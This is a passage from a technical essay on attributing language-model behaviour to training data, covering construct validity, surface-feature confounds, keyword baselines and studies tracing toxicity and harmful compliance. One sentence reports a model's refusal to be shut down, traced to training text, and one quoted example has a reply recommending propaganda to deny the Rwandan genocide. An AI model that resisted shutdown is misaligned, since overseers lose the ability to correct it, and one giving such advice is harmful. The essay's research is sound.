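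Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. The investigator could write another probe set in a different style, or make the model choose between a kind reply and a sneering one, and check whether the new probes trace the behaviour to the same documents as the original set. Work by Paulo and colleagues on emergent misalignment provides some evidence of this kind, because scores from questions on one subject predicted harmful answers on others.

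Discriminant evidence is a measure's lack of agreement with measures of other things. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that may measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, which fits both explanations. It also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition unlikely. For a probe set, the investigator can rank the training documents again using harmless replies on the same topics, and the two rankings should differ. Lee and colleagues found that probes for different skills produced very similar rankings, so those probes lacked discriminant evidence. Crossing several behaviours with several formats tests for convergence and discrimination together.

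A correlation can put a rough limit on validity. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Cronbach and Meehl square the correlation and conclude that at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If document scores from toxic football replies correlated at 0.7 with scores from friendly football replies, the same calculation would imply that at least 49% of the reliable variance in the toxic-reply scores is unrelated to toxicity. But the assumption of independence is doubtful here, because football arguments may contain more abuse than other documents. The investigator would have to check that before dismissing half the variance as irrelevant.

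Criterion evidence comes from comparing the test with an independent measure of what the tester cares about. For an attribution, the most direct way to get it is to delete the documents identified as the cause, retrain the model and count insults to customers who appear nowhere in the probe set. A check that takes less computation is to compare the readout before and after the company's training, since the chatbot started insulting people only afterwards. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar comparison, in which church members and people who never went to church scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the church. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale.

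The criterion can be as faulty as the test. In another of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. A correlation between a rigidity test and such ratings shows that the two have something in common, but not that either measures rigidity. A language model that counts a chatbot's insults needs the same scrutiny, particularly if it also wrote the probe examples.

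### How well benchmark designers check validity

Nobody has surveyed probe sets for these kinds of evidence, but Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) surveyed their closest relatives, benchmarks, in *Measuring what Matters*. Benchmarks are the standard tests for language models. They also use a finite set of examples to stand for something general, and investigators can borrow probes from them. The survey started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, and a search of titles and abstracts for language-model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189 articles. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its items, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

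About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as "harmlessness" is. For their items, 12% relied entirely on readily available datasets, and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered some evidence of construct validity. These figures cover only what the articles report, so a benchmark may be more valid than its article shows. The reviewers' judgement also varied, with agreement between two reviewers coding the same article averaging 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

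Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, build a representative set of items, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for models having seen the items in training, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Most of these recommendations also apply to probe sets. They give the example of an exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's results on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Borrowed toxicity examples may have similar quirks from their original purpose.

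Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to put numbers on convergent and discriminant validity. The starting point is the latent factor model that psychologists use for human test scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one model's scores on all the tasks, and f is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities. L is a table of how strongly each capability affects each task, and e is the error specific to each task. Two mathematics tasks should depend strongly on the same capability, and a geography task should depend on it less.

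Kearns fitted this equation to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. The factor mostly reflects size, but someone could mistake it for general intelligence. Kearns therefore built a version in which size influences the capabilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

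The results do not support Kearns's claim that including size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity. The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task. The study included no safety benchmarks and does not support causal claims.

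Model size cannot confound an ordinary attribution, because it concerns only one model. But close agreement among the attributions for fifty insults could still reflect something much more general than contempt.

### When a language model takes the test

Psychologists developed these methods for people, and a scale that works for people may measure something else when a model answers it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies Borsboom and colleagues' condition to language models. Human anxiety involves a lasting self and bodily consequences of threat, and nobody has established that current models have either. A model that agrees with "I worry about the future" may therefore have no anxiety to measure, even if the scale's statistics look good. Lin also cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

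Probes taken from a questionnaire on human hostility might not measure a chatbot's hostility, because the chatbot could deny finding customers irritating and still insult them. The problem is more limited with human ratings of toxicity. People can judge whether a reply is toxic, because that depends on the text and its effect on readers, but their ratings can't show that the model becomes more toxic in general when that reply becomes more probable.

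Lin argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence. Using a model to classify texts requires accuracy and reliability, but attributing a psychological trait to it also requires evidence of construct validity. By that standard, "tends to insult customers" is a fairly modest construct, because one can define it by what the chatbot writes. "Despises customers" implies an attitude behind the writing and needs much more evidence.

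### Is a construct necessary at all?

An operationalist would say that the investigator can avoid all these difficulties by claiming less. An exact attribution of the loss on fifty replies is correct for those replies by Li and colleagues' definition, and asking whether it is "really" about contempt adds nothing that anyone can calculate. She can drop the word "contempt" and list separately measured behaviours instead, such as sneering about refunds and swearing about spreadsheets. She doesn't need a construct if she only wants to get rid of those fifty outputs.

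This is a serious position with a long history in psychology, and Cronbach and Meehl accept part of it. They write that a test can predict sweaty palms after a failed exam "without invoking any construct". But they object that counsellors must usually forecast behaviour in new situations, for which nobody has measured the correlation. The company faces the same problem whenever a new customer starts a chat. It could add each new situation to the list, but only after the chatbot had insulted someone in it.

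Even "those outputs" may cover more than the operationalist intends. Lin describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. If someone adds a comma to a customer's complaint, the investigator presumably still wants to remove the insult, so she is already generalising beyond her fifty examples.

Some uses of a probe set don't raise the question of validity, because the user wants the measured quantity itself. For example, a company may want to stop a model from reciting a particular private phone number in reply to a particular prompt. A researcher may want to know whether two estimators agree on the same readout, and a developer may be paid solely for a score on a fixed benchmark. They all still need an accurate estimate of the quantity.

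The question of validity arises again when the conclusion goes beyond the examples, as it does when the company filters its data to make the chatbot polite to everyone, blames a supplier for the chatbot's hostility or tells a regulator that it has removed the source of the toxicity. Establishing validity is not enough to justify these decisions because, as Kane points out, validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. The investigator might correctly trace the contempt to 2,000 conversations and still advise against deleting them, because they also contain the company's only good explanations of how refunds work.

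## When does an attribution follow wording, topic or format instead of the behaviour?

An attribution follows a surface feature when the probe examples share the feature and the training documents differ in how much of it they contain. Both conditions are necessary. If all fifty probe insults are about spreadsheets, they won't distort the ranking when the company's training documents never mention spreadsheets, but they can distort all of it when half the documents do. Collecting more insults about spreadsheets cannot fix this, but subtracting the right controls can.

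### What averaging removes

The gradient of probe example i is the sum of three parts:

gᵢ = t + s + eᵢ

- t is the target part, which comes from the disposition the investigator wants to trace, such as contempt.
- s is the shared surface part. It covers everything else the probe examples have in common, such as swear words, spreadsheets or a question-and-answer format.
- eᵢ is peculiar to example i, such as the customer's name. These parts average out to zero over many examples from the same source, because anything that did not would belong to s.

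The average gradient of n examples is t + s + ē, where ē is the average of the parts peculiar to each example. Suppose the peculiar part of a single example has a standard deviation of 0.5 in some direction. If the examples are independent, the standard deviation of ē is 0.5/√n, which is 0.1 for 25 examples and 0.05 for 100. Averaging does not change t or s, so a hundred examples give a precise estimate of t + s but no information about how much of it is s.

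Even the gain in precision depends on the examples being independent. If a language model wrote the hundred insults from five templates, insults from the same template will share quirks, and averaging all hundred may be barely steadier than averaging five.

With the simple gradient similarity from the earlier example, a document with gradient d scores t·d + s·d + ē·d. The influence function first multiplies t + s + ē by the inverse Hessian. This is the same as multiplying each part separately, so it changes their sizes but does not remove s. A surface feature's part shrinks if the rest of the training data strongly constrain that feature, and grows relative to the other parts if they do not.

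To remove s, the investigator needs controls: replies that share the surface features but lack the disposition. Their average gradient is roughly s, so subtracting it from t + s leaves roughly t. In the earlier example, the insults with swearing averaged 0.6 for contempt and 0.8 for profanity, and the friendly swearing in document B outranked the cold contempt in document A. Suppose the controls are friendly replies with just as much swearing, at (0, 0.8). Subtracting them leaves (0.6, 0), so A now scores 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 and B scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

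The controls do not have to match the probes perfectly. With these numbers, A stays ahead as long as less than about 0.38 of the original 0.8 for profanity remains. But the controls must match the probes on the feature that is distorting the attribution. A polite answer to the same spreadsheet question shares the topic but contains no swearing, so subtracting it removes the effect of the topic but not that of the profanity.

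Subtraction adds noise, because the difference between two independent averages is noisier than either. The noise of 0.1 for 25 examples rises to about 0.14, although controls that answer the same prompts as the probes can cancel some of it. Subtraction also removes anything else the two sets share. If the friendly swearing contains a little real contempt, part of the target is subtracted along with the profanity.

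### How shared words affect a gradient

The mathematics of a neural network gives shared words a head start. As Sindlinger and colleagues set out, the gradient for one of a model's linear layers is an outer product, a table made by multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another. The first list, a, is the input to the layer at some position in the text. The second, b, gives the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output there. The similarity between two such gradients simplifies to

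(a·a′)(b·b′)

For whole texts, the score is the sum of this product over every pair of positions, one in the probe and one in the document. A pair adds a lot to the score if the layer receives similar inputs at both positions and the loss pushes its outputs in the same direction. Texts that use the same word in a similar context tend to meet both conditions, while texts that share only a theme can meet them only if the model represents different words in similar ways.

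Models separate meaning from wording imperfectly. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that reused most of its words but changed the meaning. They checked whether the model's internal representation of the sentence was closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor. Mistakes caused by shared words became rarer in later layers but never disappeared. Models trained to judge similarity of meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor swapped one named thing for another, but struggled when it changed only a colour, a size or a spatial relation.

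The inputs a and a′ are representations of the kind Rizwan and colleagues measured. Their result therefore makes it plausible that wording affects both influence scores and activation directions, although they did not study attribution. With only one probe example, there are no others to average out its peculiar wording, and Kowal and colleagues warn that attributions based on single examples can favour similar syntax over similar meaning.

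### Keyword search as a rival

If influence methods mostly match words, a method that only matches words should perform about as well. The usual choice for this comparison is BM25, a search engine ranking formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its scores cannot reflect what the model learned.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, found that BM25 beat the neural methods. They trained a language model further on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each labelled with the facts it states. They then picked facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and tested whether each method could find the sentences stating them. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if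 a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct one is always second. BM25 scored 0.776, the best combination of neural methods scored 0.677, and the gradient method TracIn scored at most 0.624. The test setup helped the neural methods, since they only had to rank a shortlist that included every correct sentence.

A second test removed much of BM25's advantage. Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about made-up entities, gave each entity four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and paraphrased the relations between them. In this test, TracIn scored 1.000 and BM25 scored 0.877. Of the ten sentences each method ranked highest, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25.

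This suggests that BM25 did well on real facts partly because the questions and the Wikipedia sentences used the same words. But the invented facts were also new to the model, whereas it may have already partly learned many of the real ones from Wikipedia during its original training. That would leave a gradient method little learning to detect. The two tests cannot show how much each difference contributed.

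*FASTTRACK* (2024), a study of the same task, gives examples of how both kinds of method fail. In one, the query was a claim that a media company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, and BM25's third result was a sentence about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units. Paraphrasing also sharply reduced BM25's accuracy. TracIn missed training examples that contained the right fact but structured the question and answer differently, so format was a confound.

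Comparing an attribution method with BM25 is useful because a method that beats BM25 must be using something besides shared words. But a method that loses may still be tracing real causes if the researchers' definition of a correct answer rewards shared words.

### Do larger models look past the wording?

Later papers summarise Grosse and colleagues in opposite ways. Sindlinger and colleagues cite them when reviewing earlier work as having found that surface features drive influence, and again when discussing limitations for the idea that influence grows more abstract in larger models. The original paper supports both summaries, because what drove influence depended on the size of the model.

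The refusal to be shut down, which was traced to text about Anglican bishops in the small model and about Hal in the large one, was one of several such cases. Another query was an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips to her friends. For the 810-million-parameter model, a highly ranked passage came from a lawsuit about the clips on an elevator. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem and the next calculated the average number of friends in a group. A third query was a joke biography of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada. The small model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the large model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures.

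The researchers also translated two of their queries into Korean and Turkish, which changed nearly all the words but kept the meaning. In the smallest model, the English passages that had most influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations. Their influence on the translations increased with model size. This translation test is better evidence than the lists of passages because it doesn't depend on a reader's judgement of relevance.

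There were exceptions for both the small and larger models. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the small model's top passages often contained the necessary information. The larger models remained sensitive to word order. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply, and its influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed. When Grosse and colleagues calculated influence from only the top or bottom third of the layers, the leading passages shared phrases with the query, such as "survive and thrive". The middle third gave the most thematic matches.

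Most of this evidence is selected examples. The researchers usually left out passages whose influence was concentrated on a few words, because these often looked irrelevant, and they did not know whether that influence was an error or a real effect. They also searched only part of the training data. To save computation, one of their two search methods first picked out passages that shared keywords with the query. They warn that this could bias the results towards shared words, and any study that filters this way introduces the same surface confound before it calculates any influence.

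One comparison suggests that the small model's word matching was more than a calculation error. Its top passages clearly shared words with the queries under EK-FAC, but had no noticeable relation to them under plain gradient similarity, which was a poorer estimate of the intended quantity. Because the better approximation found more shared wording, the wording may really have been driving the readout in that model.

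### A test in which the source is known

It is hard to tell whether an attribution is right without knowing where the model learned the behaviour. To address this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a particular property. They then tested whether influence scores could identify the removed sentences.

They studied four grammatical patterns and a collection of facts about the world, such as capital cities. They used GPT-2-type models trained on corpora of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the attribution, they kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They ranked about 5 million training sentences using the contrast between a correct sentence and an incorrect one, then counted how many of the top ten had the property. They tried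 gradient similarity and two approximations of the Hessian, TrackStar and K-FAC. K-FAC is closely related to the EK-FAC method that Grosse and colleagues used. These are the results for the largest corpora.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Best share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words like "few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
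| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives like "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Reflexives are the most troubling case. Filtering out sentences that contain them reduced accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had clearly depended on those sentences. Yet influence recovered them worse than sentences with any other grammatical pattern. Filtering out "there are" sentences barely lowered accuracy, but influence recovered those best. How much the model learned from the filtered sentences evidently doesn't determine how easily influence can find them.

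BM25 recovered the reflexives perfectly, equalled the best influence method on word order in questions, and did worse on everything else. A keyword search like BM25 was almost certain to find the reflexives because Sindlinger and colleagues had identified them by their spelling. Any sentence containing "himself" counted as correct, and the two sentences in a test pair differed only in a word such as "himself" or "herself". Some of the influence scores may be too low because the filters made mistakes. In a manual check, only 62% of the sentences caught by the filter for question word order had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of those that did.

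For facts, the researchers examined the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest in the Wikipedia model. About 66% of the top ten named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. Subtracting a control from each fact may have contributed to this. "Paris is in France" and its control, "Paris is in Germany", share the word "Paris", so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the difference between France and Germany. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this happens with BM25. It could also happen to a lesser degree with influence scores from the same pairs, with the controls removing half of the fact that the researchers wanted to trace.

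Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten, though most of them also mentioned a correct name and so are included in the other figures too. The researchers blame the common practice of dividing each gradient by its length. In an invented example, let the first number in a gradient represent a city's name and the second everything else in the sentence. The fragment's gradient is (1, 0.5), that of a long sentence stating the full fact is (2, 4), and that of the probe is (1, 0). Without the division, the long sentence scores 2 and the fragment 1. With it, the fragment scores 0.89 and the long sentence 0.45, because the name makes up most of the fragment's gradient. But dropping the division can make the rankings worse. When Akyürek and colleagues dropped it, TracIn's mean reciprocal rank fell by 0.33 in one setting and 0.03 in another.

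Sindlinger and colleagues ran another check that could reveal surface matching. They compared how well missing sentences were recovered for test items the model had learned from those sentences and for the remaining items. If a method finds equally good sentences for something the model never learned, it is probably responding to the probe's text. Recovery was nearly always better for the learned items, but the gap was small for reflexives and for word order in questions.

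As noted earlier, attribution for reflexives and words like "anymore" needed the contrast, while the correct sentence alone was enough for the other patterns. The difference may depend on how much of the sentence belongs to the target. In "The boy hurt himself", only the agreement between "boy" and "himself" belongs to the target, but the rest of the sentence also contributes to the gradient. In "There are few cars", the pattern takes up most of the sentence. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it.

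### Subtracting the corrected output

The contrastive score comes from Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, who wanted to find the training examples that made models put false statements into summaries. For each false summary, a person made the smallest edit that corrected it. The score of a training example z is then

C(z) = S(z, false summary) − S(z, corrected summary)

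where S measures how much z promotes an output. If S is a gradient-based influence score, this is the same as subtracting one matched control from each probe, because the influence of a difference between two gradients is the difference between their influences.

Ladhak and colleagues explain why text generation needs a contrastive score more than simple classification does. If a classifier chooses between "spam" and "not spam", making one answer less likely makes the other more likely. A summary has countless alternatives, so a training example can make both the false summary and the corrected one more likely, for instance by teaching the model about football reports. An ordinary influence score would attribute the error to that example, while the contrastive score largely cancels the example's effect.

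In practice they replaced the gradient formula with a more direct calculation, training one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected summaries and another on the false ones. A training example got a high score if the first copy fitted it worse than the second. They then trained a small classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to score the rest of the data.

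To test the method, they planted errors in a dataset of news summaries by swapping place names, for example writing "China" in the summary of an article about England. Each kind of swap affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training data, and the method used only five false summaries. Averaged over four kinds of swap, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.93 for the full method, 0.13 for BM25 and 0.03 for TracIn. For the swap from London to Belfast, the full method scored 0.96. The score fell to 0.86 without the classifier, and to 0.18 without both the classifier and the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 0.02 to 0.87, so the benefit did not depend on the new way of calculating influence.

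The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. A model trained on *New York Times* summaries named people who did not appear in the article in 18.1% of its summaries. Ladhak and colleagues corrected 20 of these summaries, traced the errors, deleted the 50,000 highest-ranked training examples and retrained. The rate fell to 5.2%, with a small loss in summary quality. Deleting the same number of examples chosen by BM25 reduced the rate only to 14.8%, and deleting those chosen by TracIn reduced it only to 17.9%. These figures are for the full method, so the contrast does not account for all of the improvement.

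A contrast removes only what the two versions share, so a surface feature that changes with the behaviour stays in the result. Place names suit a contrast unusually well because the edit changes one word, and that word is the whole error. Contempt is harder to isolate. If the investigator corrects "Your formula is missing a closing bracket, you idiot" by deleting the last two words, the contrast mostly traces the phrase "you idiot". If she rewrites the reply to be warm and patient, she probably makes it longer, and the contrast then traces length as well.

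### Surface match or real cause?

A sentence without the target property may still have taught the model the behaviour, although such sentences have counted as mistakes so far. A model could learn something about pronouns from "The boy hurt his knee" without ever seeing "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the influential sentences without the target pattern were related to it in similar ways. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with facts. A model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, but their labels counted only literal statements of the fact.

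*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides the best evidence for this objection. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers deleted the 60,000 most influential training sentences among those that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting point. They compared the result with the effect of deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

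Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones for all 15 patterns and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences therefore helped cause the models' performance, even though none of them should have contained the pattern.

Grammar explains more of the result than shared vocabulary does. For the 11 patterns where the researchers could compare structures, the influential sentences met some of the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the models with reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, although its own subject doesn't contain one. Shared vocabulary does not explain the result, because deleting the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25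 scores did less damage, even though they were about twice as similar in vocabulary to the test sentences. The damage was also specific to each pattern. Deleting a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered performance on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting another pattern's evidence lowered it by 0.3.

The researchers tested the retrained models on new sentence pairs, but these used the same templates and limited vocabulary as the probes. Accuracy could therefore fall because a model had lost the grammar or because it had become worse at that style of sentence. The researchers raise this possibility for the patterns their models had barely learned, which generally showed the largest losses. The experiment was also limited to models with only 67 million parameters, and the filters may have missed some sentences that contained the pattern.

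A document can therefore be a real cause of the surface part alone. The friendly swearing about the printer, for example, does make sworn insults more probable. Retraining without a group of documents can show whether they affect the readout. If deleting them changes the readout no more than deleting similar documents at random, the attribution was probably wrong, unless other documents teach the same thing and make up for the loss. Finding out whether the documents affect the behaviour also requires testing the retrained model on examples that lack the suspected surface feature.

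Nobody has tested the sentences that mention only Paris by removing them and retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without the sentences their filters had caught, but not without those ranked highest by influence. For the chatbot, one could delete the cheerful printer conversations, retrain, and count both insults that contain swearing and polite sneers. If the swearing declines and the sneering continues, the conversations were a cause of the swearing but not of the contempt.

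## What do attributions of toxicity and bias actually trace?

Researchers use the word "toxicity" for both the swearing and the contempt in the customer-service example, and also for a model's willingness to help with a crime. In attribution studies, the word has stood for at least four behaviours:

- **abusive language**, such as swearing, slurs and threats
- **veiled insults**, such as offensive jokes that contain no abusive words
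- **harmful instructions**, such as advice on spreading propaganda, which is often perfectly polite
- **compliance with harmful requests**, meaning that the model answers instead of refusing, whatever the answer contains.

A model can show one of these without the others. A chatbot that swears at customers may still refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

### Veiled insults

Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, chose their probes to find toxicity that ordinary labels missed. They first trained a classifier to copy the judgements of Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. This classifier recognised 97.2% of overtly offensive posts but only 1.2% of veiled insults, such as a joke implying that slow drivers must be women.

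The classifier's training data contained 2,000 overtly offensive posts, 8,000 harmless posts and 2,000 veiled insults wrongly labelled as harmless. Another 100 veiled insults served as probes. The readout was the loss on the wrong label, so the most influential posts were those that made the classifier more likely to label veiled insults as harmless. The attribution therefore traced a classifier's mistake rather than a model's tendency to write insults.

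Han and Tsvetkov selected the veiled insults and the harmless posts so that both groups had the same average Perspective score as random Reddit posts, about 0.17. A method therefore could not find the insults just by looking for swear words. Of the 2,000 posts that TracIn ranked highest, 961 were veiled insults, compared with 400 expected by chance. The influence function found 806.

The probes explain only part of TracIn's result. Ranking the posts by their own training loss, which ignores the probes, found 775 insults and achieved about two-thirds of TracIn's improvement over chance. Cutting the probe set from 100 examples to 20 did not change TracIn's result, perhaps because veiled insults have a lot in common, or because the ranking mostly picked out posts whose labels looked wrong. The ranking also mixed different kinds of insult. For a probe about a wife's chastity, TracIn's top result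 was a homophobic remark, so an investigator tracing insults to women would also have collected insults to other groups.

Han and Tsvetkov corrected the labels of the insults among the 2,000 posts that TracIn ranked highest, then retrained the classifier. It recognised 37.5% of new veiled insults, compared with 76.0% when every label in the training data was correct.

### Abusive language

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of toxicity in language models. They first tried to use a model's own output as probes, but too little of it was toxic and the toxic passages were not varied enough. They instead used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts with continuations, and kept the continuations that the Detoxify classifier marked as toxic. They averaged the gradients of these probes and used an EK-FAC influence function to rank the training documents of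 a 160-million-parameter model.

This direct approach worked poorly. Deleting up to 10% of the training data, starting with the most influential documents, lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the data lowered toxicity by 33%, but the retrained model was much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues argue that toxic continuations consist largely of punctuation and common words like "the", so documents can score highly for reasons unrelated to toxicity. They also argue that a single score for a document of several thousand tokens can hide one abusive sentence among many harmless ones.

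To deal with the common words, they changed the readout to a difference:

B = average log-probability of the toxic continuations − average log-probability of the non-toxic continuations

The non-toxic continuations were separate passages with low Detoxify scores, not polite rewrites of the toxic ones. If the toxic passages were more often about politics, for example, the difference would still partly trace politics.

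Because the documents were long, they scored every training token separately. They selected the tokens with the top 1% of scores, giving priority to documents that had many of them, and added one neighbouring token on each side until they had 2% of the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) supports scoring tokens separately, although it concerns invented facts rather than toxicity. In its tests, counting only a document's top-scoring tokens increased the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points compared with averaging over all its tokens.

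Coalson and colleagues then retrained their models with a penalty for giving the selected tokens a high probability. They had each model continue every prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered that share from 59.1% to 6.5%. Filtering the training documents with Detoxify instead lowered it to 35.7%. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

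The penalty accounts for much of the 6.5% result, so a fairer test of the attribution is to leave the selected tokens out of the training objective without penalising them. In a model with 410 million parameters, this lowered the share from 57.5% to about 26%, compared with 33.4% for filtering with Detoxify. The attribution had evidently found tokens that mattered. The researchers varied five other settings but not the subtraction, so its contribution is unknown.

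The probes seem to have traced explicit abuse better than veiled insults. Detoxify, which was trained mostly on explicit abuse, both labelled the probes and scored the results. As scored by a classifier designed for implicit toxicity, the 1-billion-parameter model's share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56.3% to 23.0%, a factor of 2.4, compared with a factor of 9 under Detoxify.

### Harmful instructions and compliance

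The "toxicity/bias filtering" task in the DATE-LM benchmark is not mainly about abusive language. In one of its unsafe examples, a user asks how to convince people that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the reply calmly recommends fake news articles and propaganda.

Jiao and colleagues built the task by training a model on 10,000 ordinary conversations mixed with unsafe examples from one of three datasets: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench. An attribution method has to rank the unsafe examples above all the ordinary conversations. Its reference examples (the probe set) are 10 to 30 more prompts with replies from the same dataset as the unsafe examples.

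This is the homogeneous version. The heterogeneous version adds between 66 and 121 refusals of harmful requests to the training data. In one, a user asks how to treat women as the Taliban did, and the reply is a refusal. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, but a developer would want to keep them.

Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods with safety classifiers such as Wildguard, which judge a text without using the trained model. They also tested Rep-Sim, a simple baseline that compares the model's activations on two texts. LESS is a version of gradient similarity adapted to language models. These are the average AUPRC scores, with the attribution methods and Rep-Sim applied to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

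| Method | Homogeneous | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The refusals barely affected Wildguard, but they lowered the average score of every attribution method on all three models. On Pythia-1B, a smaller model, EK-FAC fell from 0.571 to 0.313. Gradient similarity ranked the unsafe examples in JailbreakBench perfectly for that model without the refusals, but its score dropped to 0.434 with them. A method can evidently do well on the homogeneous version by detecting harmful requests, or even the style of a particular dataset, without distinguishing compliance from refusal. None of the methods subtracted a refusal of the same request from each reference example, which would have cancelled out the request itself.

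The choice of reference replies mattered even more. Jiao and colleagues normally used replies from the dataset but also tried unsafe replies written by the trained model. For Pythia-1B in the homogeneous version, switching to the model's replies lowered LESS's score from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-Response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, no better than chance. They attribute the drop to noise in the model's replies. Another likely reason is that the dataset replies come from the same source as the planted examples, so they share a style that the model's own replies lack. This is a serious limitation for investigators, who normally want to explain what their own model wrote.

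*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* also avoids using the model's own long replies as probes. Its probes for this task were a small set of unsafe training examples that a classifier proposed and people checked. These probes are used to find other training examples that resemble known bad ones, which is somewhat different from finding what caused the model's reply.

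The method that best finds the planted examples does not necessarily find the most damaging ones. In the homogeneous version, Jiao and colleagues deleted each method's top 30 examples, retrained the 8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o judge its replies. Although Rep-Sim had been much better at finding the unsafe examples, deleting LESS's choices made the model safer on all three datasets. On ToxicChat, the rate of fully unsafe replies was 40.7% without filtering, 29.3% after Rep-Sim and 22.7% after LESS. Some of these differences may be chance, since deleting Rep-Sim's choices raised the rate on JailbreakBench from 60% to 74%.

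Later papers do not appear to have reported scores on this task. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues used a different test. They report near-perfect precision in finding harmful training data with their method, RepT, and moderate to low precision with LESS.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* and Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 both traced compliance. The former uses the probability that a model begins its answer with "I can't", which measures compliance more directly than the loss on a whole harmful reply because the content of any harmful instructions has no direct effect on it. But a measure based on one phrase is confounded by wording. DATE-LM's refusal about the Taliban begins "I'm sorry", and a model that learned to refuse in those words could have a low probability of saying "I can't".

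### Three meanings of "bias"

The DATE-LM task covers, at most, harmful content about different groups. Despite its name, it does not compare how a model treats those groups. Other studies use "bias" to mean three different things, and each meaning needs a different probe set.

An attribution of toxicity or bias may trace negative sentiment about a named entity, such as a politician. The probes need favourable and unfavourable statements about that entity, and the same statements about comparable entities. Without that comparison, the investigator can't tell whether the model is negative about one politician or about politicians in general.

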